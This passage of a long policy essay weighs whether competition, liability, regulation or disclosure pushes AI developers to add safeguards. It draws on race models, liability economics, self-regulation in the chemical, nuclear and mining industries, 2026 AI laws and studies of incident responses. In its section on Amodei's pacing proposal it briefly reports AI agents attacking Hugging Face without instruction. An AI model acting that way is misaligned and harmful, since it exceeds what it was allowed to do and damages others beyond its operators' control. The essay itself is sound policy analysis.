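|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
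| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest in every column. Enmity and μ determine whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. Recommending mergers is a problem for the market view, which needs several rivals so that customers can switch.

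### How well the model fits AI companies

The model's assumption of a single winner fits the AI industry poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars from overlapping products, and a company whose AI falls behind can release a better one a few months later, so the prize isn't permanent. Losing one round is far from the worst possible outcome, so enmity (e) should be fairly low, and in the model, teams with low enmity take more care. The model also has no second round in which anyone could learn from an incident, whereas a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice usually survives and changes the chatbot. The model is therefore of little use for understanding ordinary failures.

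The assumptions become more plausible for a system that could help build its own successor. A small lead might then grow quickly, and a disaster might leave no chance to repair it. Waiting for the first incident would also be most dangerous with such a system.

In another respect, the model may overstate companies' reasons to be careful. It assigns a disaster a payoff of 0 for every team, including the one that caused it, and the teams still skimp on safety. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a company has even less reason to be careful. On the other hand, the model leaves out safety work that makes a product more useful and slows development little or not at all.

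In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to knowing nothing about anyone's capability. That has probably changed, because developers now publish scores on shared tests, which give each a reasonable idea of who is ahead. In the model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But the model only covers knowledge of capability, so it doesn't show that openness is bad in general. Knowing how careful a rival is being could make an agreement possible, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder trust.

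In a more recent model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms also cut corners when being first carries enormous rewards. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Making such a commitment convincing is difficult because a company can reverse it as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

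### A developer's case for slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) warns that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse. He proposes that developers slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He is calling for this now because AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and because in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weaker ones available then.

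Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so that they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step on its own, but Amodei wants the other two to be taken collectively. He says that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He would have less need to promise this if a company could slow down alone without losing business to competitors.

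Anthropic had already made a similar offer, saying it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. A company in the prisoner's dilemma above would behave this way if it preferred that both companies add the guardrail. Axios reports that Altman also said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Experts also told Fortune (2026) that a company slowing down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals.

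All of these speakers have interests at stake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and some readers took it for marketing. A limit on everyone's progress would also help protect a company already near the front. But Anthropic depends on new models for most of its revenue, so a real slowdown could hurt it badly.

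Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Alberto thinks other developers will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, Hassabis could gain from anything that slows those two companies, although DeepMind would have to accept the same limits. Hassabis's support is therefore weak evidence that competition has eroded safeguards at Google. The events of December 2022 are a better guide to whether it has.

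Competition law may prevent the companies from making such an agreement. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that even cooperation on safety could draw regulators' scrutiny. Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what is allowed. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination will need government support, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown. There is a case for keeping the competition rules strict, because they also protect customers from companies that would agree to raise prices and present it as a safety measure.

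### Replies from defenders of the market

Amodei (2026) himself gives the best-developed reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

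Competition for staff plausibly works this way, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he doesn't count the practices that spread. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay he proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, so he evidently doesn't think the race to the top is enough.

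Rivals do copy one another's safeguards. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators soon after the essay appeared. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has also been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In the worked example, once rivals copy the guardrail, the lost use falls from $45 million back towards $20 million and the guardrail pays for itself again. However, the safeguards that spread most easily are probably those that lose few customers. Companies can also follow one another in loosening safeguards, as when Anthropic relaxed its data-retention rule after OpenAI had offered business customers better terms.

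AI companies sometimes adopt seemingly voluntary restraints when governments are already taking an interest. Olson (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed to let American officials test new models early. The White House was exploring ways to set standards at the time, so the companies may have hoped to influence those standards or avoid stricter ones.

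Leading companies have also delayed products and paused training, several times in 2026 alone. This counts against the strongest version of the competition view, in which competition always prevents companies from stopping. But in the race model, when everyone knows who is ahead, a team with a comfortable lead takes more precautions, so delays by the leaders are consistent with the model. A delay by a company that a rival was about to overtake would be stronger evidence against the competition view. OpenAI's behaviour in late 2022 was mixed. It kept postponing GPT-4 because the model sometimes produced hate speech and misinformation, according to the New York Times article. In the meantime it released ChatGPT with an older, weaker model, partly to see how the public would react and partly to get ahead of competitors such as Anthropic.

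## The view that law and outside pressure supply the incentive

Drug companies also race one another to market, but they don't generally win by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that the most plausible explanation is that established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. Regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers together raise the minimum standard of safety to a level the public will accept. On this view, competition in AI is dangerous mainly because these pressures are weaker there.

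People who hold this view agree with Huang that companies follow their interest, but think courts, regulators and forced disclosure largely determine what that interest is. A company that adds a guardrail because it expects victims to sue is protecting its profits, but a court or legislature created that incentive and could remove it. Since Huang also relies on liability, much of his disagreement with them is about whether existing law is enough.

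Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give several reasons why pressure from customers and liability might not be enough to make AI companies invest adequately in safety. Buyers can't inspect a complex model for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. The developer may not understand its model well enough to predict how it will fail, and an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions even if it would have to pay for every accident. Some harms are also too diffuse for a lawsuit. If people gradually stop trusting what they read online, a court could not easily hold one developer responsible.

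Askell and colleagues use facial recognition as their main example of a harm to outsiders. Microsoft argued in 2018 that people could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation that would make companies invest in preventing such uses. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to work out how much care the incentives would produce in the worst case.

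### How liability changes the decision

In the worked example, increasing what the company pays per incident from $200 million to $400 million raises the guardrail's yearly saving to $24 million. That is more than the guardrail's $20 million cost, so the company has a financial reason to add it before anyone has been hurt.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this reasoning fails. In his model, a company spends x on care, and an accident that does harm L happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm,

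x + p(x)L.

At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one more dollar of expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum and chooses the same level. But a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets are y, and y is less than L, a company that cares only about its average profit minimises

x + p(x)y

instead, and takes too little care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and treats the accident as if it cost $30,000. With few enough assets, the injurer takes no care at all. The same limit also affects whether a company enters a dangerous business in the first place. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it could lose only the $100 million.

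The incentive also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the whole $400 million in the worked example is damages the company would owe victims, and that a court would regard the guardrail as required care. The guardrail then lowers the yearly chance of having to pay from 10 to 4 per cent under strict liability, and from 10 per cent to zero under negligence.

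| Company's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it add the $20 million guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $9 million | $15 million | Under neither rule |
| $250 million | $15 million | $25 million | Only under negligence |
| $400 million | $24 million | $40 million | Under both |

A negligence rule can therefore get adequate care from companies that couldn't pay for the whole accident. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release products that do more harm than good. The result also assumes that the court knows how much care is right, which is a large assumption for AI. Toner told the Senate that the industry had no agreed standard even for how much testing is enough.

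### Harm larger than any company

The biggest AI developers have far more than $400 million, so the limit on what they can pay matters mainly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of helping to cause $1 trillion of damage, and a $20 million guardrail would cut that chance by 60 per cent. The guardrail would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year, but it would reduce the expected losses of a company with $200 billion to lose by only $12 million. The company would leave the guardrail out, even if it knew the odds exactly and expected the courts to work perfectly.

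Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophic failures, and add that a company may expect no court judgment if the legal system can't keep up or can't enforce its rulings. They conclude that if AI advances in sudden leaps, preventive measures such as industry self-regulation or international oversight may do more than liability and customer pressure, which follow a failure.

Companies have little reason to buy enough insurance. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 could insure against a $100,000 loss, but seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that he would never have had to pay. In the model, people who dislike risk buy no insurance if their assets are too low, and those who are indifferent to risk never buy it. A law could make developers buy insurance, but whether that would make them more careful depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer can set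 a lower premium for a company with a safety device if it can easily check that the device is there. It has more trouble checking behaviour, such as how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI insurer could probably verify that a developer runs a filter, but not so easily that its staff read the alerts with care. If the insurer can't tell how careful a developer is, full cover may make the developer less careful than it was without insurance.

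Shavell (2005) examines another remedy, requiring anyone taking part in a risky activity to have a minimum level of assets. That would keep out those with the least to lose, but in AI it would also keep out many start-ups.

### Chemicals

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association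 had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions each facility had to report under federal law, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared the result with what they would expect from a facility of that size and type. The companies that joined the program started out dirtier than others in their sectors and then improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out.

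The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although this test relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They also allow that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the timing alone doesn't show that the programme caused this.

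Like the chemical companies, developers that publish frontier safety frameworks choose their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether they have met them. But a single AI developer has more reputation of its own to protect, because millions of people know ChatGPT by name, while people who lived away from the chemical plants hardly distinguished one company from another. However, King and Lenox could detect the programme's failure only because the law already required companies to report their emissions, and nobody has a comparable count of the harm done by each AI model.

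King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. He also cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If that is right, the programme's poor early record helped bring about improvements, but only after outsiders had measured it.

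### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, according to King and Lenox's summary of his work. He also emphasised the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown.

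This study covered one industry and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the institute's work from everything else that changed after the accident. But its result fits the one from chemicals well, because the two programmes differed in just the way that should matter if this view is right.

The nuclear operators were also fewer, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business. AI has few leading developers too, and they share the risk that one company's incident will bring regulation on all of them. But they compete fiercely, and an AI institute modelled on the nuclear one would need the backing of a regulator that can order shutdowns.

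### Watching and threatening

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked what makes companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

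Facilities followed through more often when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the view. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky says the lesson is that regulators' monitoring matters more than their threats, and reports Short's suggestion that activists could monitor companies too. Perhaps companies that volunteer freely are more committed to the promise than companies that promise whatever will make a threat go away. An AI company that signs a pledge just as lawmakers are debating a bill may belong to the second group.

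Facilities under the Clean Air Act could still expect an inspector who knew what to measure, but AI developers mostly can't expect one, and they can change a model in ways an outsider wouldn't notice. The result probably applies best where outside evaluators have continuing access to a developer, rather than a few days with a model just before release.

### Mining

The most useful evidence for legislators may come from a mine-safety disclosure rule that added no safety requirement and released no new information. The federal mine-safety agency had published every mine's violations and injuries on its website since 2000. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to also include their mines' safety records in their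 financial reports.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners didn't file such reports. After the rule took effect, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. Productivity also fell, which added labour costs of about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

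Christensen and colleagues found that the mines of listed and unlisted companies had followed similar trends from 2000 until the rule, and had responded alike to a 2006 mine-safety law that covered both. These findings address the concern that public anger over the disaster fell more heavily on large listed companies and would have changed their mines without the rule. Inspectors also didn't seem to be going easy on the listed companies, since the less serious citations that the new rule didn't cover did not increase.

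Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that when a mining company had to announce that an inspector had issued an order over an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41 per cent on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. This partly supports the case for market incentives, because shareholders helped punish unsafe mines, but they did so only after a law required companies to announce the orders.

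AI developers that sell shares to the public will also have to file financial reports, so safety disclosures in those reports could work for them too. But they have no equivalent of the mine-safety agency, which inspects every underground mine at least four times a year. Mining companies had to publish the agency's findings, not their own opinion of their safety. Mine injuries are also frequent enough to be counted, while the AI failures that worry people most may be rare or may never have happened.

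Mining also shows that pressure after a disaster can make companies safer at a cost greater than the benefit. Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied other mines in the same state after a disaster, assuming that the disaster made future accidents more expensive for them. In the second year, accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower, but productivity was also 11 per cent lower. Using standard values for lives and injuries, they estimate that the lost production cost 2.51 times as much as the added safety was worth.

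### The law on advanced AI in late 2026

The European Union has the widest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly revenue of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million.

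The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This helps victims who can't show what happened inside a model, but it doesn't address harm that exceeds a company's assets.

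California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026.

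New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has banned companies from offering AI therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

Congress has not passed a law that sets binding safety duties for frontier models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Ordinary state law on negligence and defective products still applies to AI companies, and lawsuits over chatbots are testing how far it applies.

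For an American developer, then, the fines are small and the reporting duties matter more. If this view is right, developers should be responding mainly to the European Commission, to private lawsuits and to what the new reports reveal about them.

### Objections and replies

Critics such as Harrison say that rules favour large companies because compliance has fixed costs. A reporting system that costs $5 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but a tiny share of OpenAI's. California's revenue threshold largely answers this, since $5 million is at most 1 per cent of revenue for a company above it. But the threshold exempts small developers, and Shavell's analysis implies that liability restrains them least because they have the least to lose. A legislature therefore can't fully protect start-ups and also make every developer take care. It could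 exempt small companies only while their models are weak, which is roughly what a threshold on computing does, but more efficient training may make such a threshold out of date.

Forced disclosure may also not achieve much, because companies can fill their reports with boilerplate. King and Lenox describe how a shared code of conduct can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell the irresponsible members from the rest. Published safety frameworks could work in the same way. Disclosure worked in mining because companies had to report specific findings by somebody else. By this standard, California's law is only partly promising. Its incident reports go to a state emergency office, and the public sees anonymous summaries, so investors can't punish the company concerned as they punished mine owners. Confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed report might teach attackers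 how to repeat an incident and companies may report more candidly in private, but it means that the state has to supply the pressure itself.

The hardest objection is that law lags behind the technology. Askell and colleagues, who are sympathetic to regulation, accept that regulators may not understand AI well enough to write good rules, that badly designed rules can increase risks, and that companies can move to countries with weaker rules. Liability avoids some of these problems because a legislature only has to make companies pay for harm. It doesn't have to predict which safeguards will be needed, because the companies can use their greater knowledge of AI to prevent the harm. They can start before the first case reaches court, provided they expect to lose it. They have less reason to expect that if the law is uncertain, and a developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within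 two years may not worry much about a judgment that is five years away.

Legislatures also tend to act only after people have been hurt, which is what supporters of this view criticise companies for doing. Congress created the mine-safety agency in 1977, after a fire at the Sunshine Mine in Idaho killed 91 workers in 1972. It passed the 2006 law after two accidents killed 14, and the disclosure rule after Upper Big Branch. But a rule also binds companies that haven't had an accident, including those that would otherwise have waited for one before adding safeguards.

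## How often companies change their systems after an incident

Companies should change their products after most serious incidents if the market makes them correct themselves, but should often leave the products unchanged if competition weakens safeguards. Counting responses across many incidents gives a rough idea of how often companies respond, but it can't settle which view is right because motive is hard to infer from a count.

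### Counts from 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-maintained public collection of AI incidents and controversies. For all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024, they recorded what companies, regulators, victims, journalists and others did afterwards.

Three researchers read through the entries, and the team used 200 of them to develop ten categories of action. The team then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to apply the categories to the whole collection. The model received each entry's summary and linked news articles. It first listed who had done what, then marked whether the text described each of the ten actions, who had taken it, and which passage showed this. The results for the six categories most relevant to companies are below.

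| Action after the incident | Incidents | Share of all 1,060 | Incidents in which an AI company took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% | 489 |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% | 97 |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% | 109 |
| New or revised law or company policy | 79 | 7.5% | 29 |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | 53 |
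| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | 39 |

Companies made public statements more than four times as often as they changed a design. The statements included apologies, denials and attempts to shift the blame. For example, when a driver sued Tesla over a crash involving its automated driving system, the company published the car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

The 10.6 per cent for design changes is the closest measure of how often companies add safeguards, but it excludes some of them. After a defamatory video, Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos, limited its tool to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics and race. Tesla removed its "Assertive" driving mode from about 50,000 cars after regulators raised safety concerns. Xiao and colleagues counted Synthesia's response as a policy change and Tesla's as a recall. Companies took at least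 one of the four relevant actions (a design change, a removal or recall, a policy change or a discontinuation) in 274 incidents (26 per cent) if the categories did not overlap, or 109 (10 per cent) if they overlapped as much as possible. Even the higher figure would overstate the number of new safeguards, because some removals only deleted material, such as photographs of Australian children in training data.

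The language model's mistakes add more uncertainty. Human coders checked its work on 200 entries, 20 for each category, and agreed with it about the action in 87 per cent of cases. For design changes they agreed in only 16 of 20. Half of those 20 entries had a design change and half didn't, apparently according to the model's own labels. If the model wrongly found a change in all four disputed entries, the true share of incidents with a design change would be about 6 per cent. If it wrongly found three changes and missed one, the share would be about 16 per cent, because missing a change in one of every ten entries would add about 95 changes across the 948 that it labelled as having none. A check on 20 entries can't narrow the range much further.

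The researchers judged that 671 entries, or 63 per cent, had a tangible outcome beyond words. But these outcomes included consequential investigations and changes of staff, which can leave the product unchanged.

The counts also don't show why companies changed their systems. Regulators and other public bodies imposed fines, bans or similar penalties in 101 incidents, and companies changed a design in 109, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how many incidents had both. If most of the redesigns came with a penalty, that would support the view that the law supplies the incentive. Many redesigns without any official action would instead support the view that the market does.

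Ending a product or feature was the rarest of the ten actions in the whole collection, which is unsurprising because a company that withdraws a feature gives up whatever the feature earned. *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a 2024 study by Johnson and colleagues, examined how organisations abandon algorithms after a public backlash. Xiao and colleagues cite it for the criticism that withdrawing a product can be a superficial fix, which lets a company avoid explaining or repairing what went wrong. A withdrawal stops the harm while it lasts, but Xiao and colleagues note that similar functions sometimes return in a modified form. The entry for the withdrawal may not include that return.

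### What companies say afterwards

When a company publishes what went wrong, its rivals can avoid the same mistake and its customers can judge whether the fix is adequate. Aviation works roughly this way, since specialist investigators examine accidents and publish detailed findings that airlines and manufacturers learn from. The founders of the AI Incident Database had this model in mind, and since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers, hoping to collect similar explanations.

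The AI Incident Database contains very few company responses to incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database as it stood on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, mostly from the news. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents, or 5 per cent of all incidents. The paper found that 97 per cent of these reports did not meet the database's definition of a response, which must be public, official and from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system, and that only five did. (One passage of the paper says five out of 64, but 163 is the total that fits the 97 per cent.) None of the five seems to have been submitted to the database directly by a company.

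Many of the other tagged reports described how victims, parents or lawmakers had reacted. Others quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, in which the company often blamed someone else. After Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that people wrote the articles. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the program themselves.

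The official responses weren't much more informative. They included Microsoft's blog post about its Tay chatbot, Google's statement about Gemini's historical images, and a report from the operator of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly have denied these incidents, and each said it meant to learn and improve. But Richards and colleagues found that the responses didn't explain what the companies had learnt or would do differently.

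This evidence is about disclosure, and a company can fix a product without announcing it. Richards and her colleagues also set a high standard for a substantial response. They considered one response mostly insubstantial even though the company had temporarily disabled a feature. Disabling a feature is a guardrail, and users may care more about it than about a detailed explanation.

### Who gets a response

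The response rate also varied with who was responsible. In about 45 per cent of the 962 incidents, the same organisation had built and deployed the system, so it was clear whom to ask for a response. These incidents made up only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response, or roughly 16 responses in 433 incidents (4 per cent). Where neither the developer nor the deployer was known, the rate was about 14 in 90, or 15 per cent.

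The second rate is higher only because the editors tagged responses by people and institutions other than companies. Four-fifths of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, the editors tagged 21 responses, which recorded what parents, the school, the police and politicians did.

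Companies seem to respond better to incidents that harm organisations than to those that harm individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its Tay chatbot exposed users to abuse, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. Richards and her colleagues call their evidence on this point tentative, and it rests on few responses. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from Klein and Leffler's model, since an organisation can usually reduce a supplier's sales more than a single user can.

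Users did better when a law already covered the harm. In seven of the incidents with responses, the organisation that harmed users had both developed and deployed the system. Public authorities held the company to account in three of these, sometimes under existing trade or data-protection law. In the other four, responses ranged from merely acknowledging the incident to temporarily disabling a feature. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the view that outside pressure affects companies more than embarrassment alone.

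Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a language model and another puts it into a product. Richards and her colleagues found no response from a large technology company to incidents of this kind, even though such companies had responded to similar failures in chatbots they ran themselves. The developer can say the business customer chose how to use the model, while the customer may have no way to change the model.

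Government deployers were hardly more forthcoming. One of the few tagged responses concerned the Detroit police, who added safeguards to their procedures for using facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology. An incident can therefore lead to a real safeguard even if the developer changes nothing.

### Why the rates may mislead

Neither study gives a separate rate for chatbots or for the largest AI developers. A rate for all incidents is a poor substitute because the databases contain many events after which the developer had little to fix or nobody could identify the developer. Two roundups by Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, group the 257 incidents added between February and July 2026. Of these, 90 were mainly scams or political manipulation, including a fake video in which a well-known Albanian doctor appeared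 to promote a "miracle" cream. Only 20 were in the groups for chatbots and their effects on users, and another 23 concerned AI agents or cybersecurity. These groups don't measure how common each harm is, but they show that much of a database-wide response rate may have nothing to do with whether OpenAI or Google fixes its chatbot.

The AIAAIC repository also lists controversies in which critics objected to the product's purpose. The start-up Moodbeam, criticized for monitoring workers' emotions, defended its product as a way to support remote workers. No safeguard would have satisfied anyone who thought employers shouldn't monitor emotions at all. Counting such a case as a failure to add a safeguard makes companies look less responsive than they are.

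A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for notorious incidents. Suppose that 60 of Xiao and colleagues' 1,060 incidents became notorious, and that companies changed their designs after 48 of those (80 per cent) and after 64 of the other 1,000. The total would still be 112, the number that the study found. This split is invented, but the published totals don't rule it out. Testing the idea would require a measure of how much attention each incident received. The number of reports in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure, Richards and her colleagues explain, because a few prolific volunteers submit many of the reports and stop when they find nothing new or run out of time.

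If companies do change their systems more often after publicized incidents, defenders of the market could correctly say that companies respond when customers hear about a harm, and critics could correctly answer that most victims' cases never become widely known.

Repeated failures also make it hard to measure how often companies change their systems. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database had 41 entries for Tesla crashes among incidents in which a large technology company had harmed its own users. If a single software update had fixed the underlying fault after the last crash, a count by incident would show a change after one crash in 41, or about 2 per cent, while a count by fault would show 100 per cent. Neither figure would be much use to a legislator without an explanation of why the update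 came only after 41 crashes.

The recorded rate of design changes is too low, partly because journalists don't report every change. Xiao and colleagues accept that they may have missed changes that companies didn't disclose. Developers often improve a chatbot by releasing a new model, and articles about an incident six months earlier won't mention it. Entries from late 2024 had hardly any time to receive follow-up coverage before the researchers collected them. In the prompt they publish as an example, the researchers also told the language model to count only what the text explicitly stated.

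Other errors can make companies seem to change their systems more often than they do. News stories often repeat a company's promise without checking whether it kept it. Air Canada said that it would update its chatbot after it gave a customer false information, and a reader or a language model could easily mistake such a promise for a change. The databases are also more likely to include incidents that were already in the news, so the response rate for all harm, reported or not, could be lower than the rate in the databases.

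The counts probably understate how often large developers change something after a well-known failure in their own products, and they are too weak to show that these companies usually ignore incidents. But they are fairly good evidence that outsiders seldom learn what a company changed. This is a problem for the market view even if companies do make changes, because customers who can't tell whether a company fixed its product can't reward it for doing so.

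Better information exists for a few incidents. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed reports. The researcher Carl Macrae used the public record to identify 24 sources of risk, including technical, organisational and cultural ones. Richards and her colleagues point out that most entries in the database have no such reports, because no comparable body investigates AI failures in general.

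### Companies named in a public audit

Testing the product again avoids many of these problems, since it doesn't depend on the company announcing a change or a journalist noticing it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii and published the results under the companies' names.

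All three products had done much worse on women with darker skin. Megvii's Face++ had an error rate of 0.8 per cent for men with lighter skin and 34.5 per cent for women with darker skin, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits. A customer who tried it mainly on white men would have noticed few errors.

Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini tested them in August 2018 on the same set of photographs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Even a fall of 17.7 points would have brought Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned women below 17 per cent.

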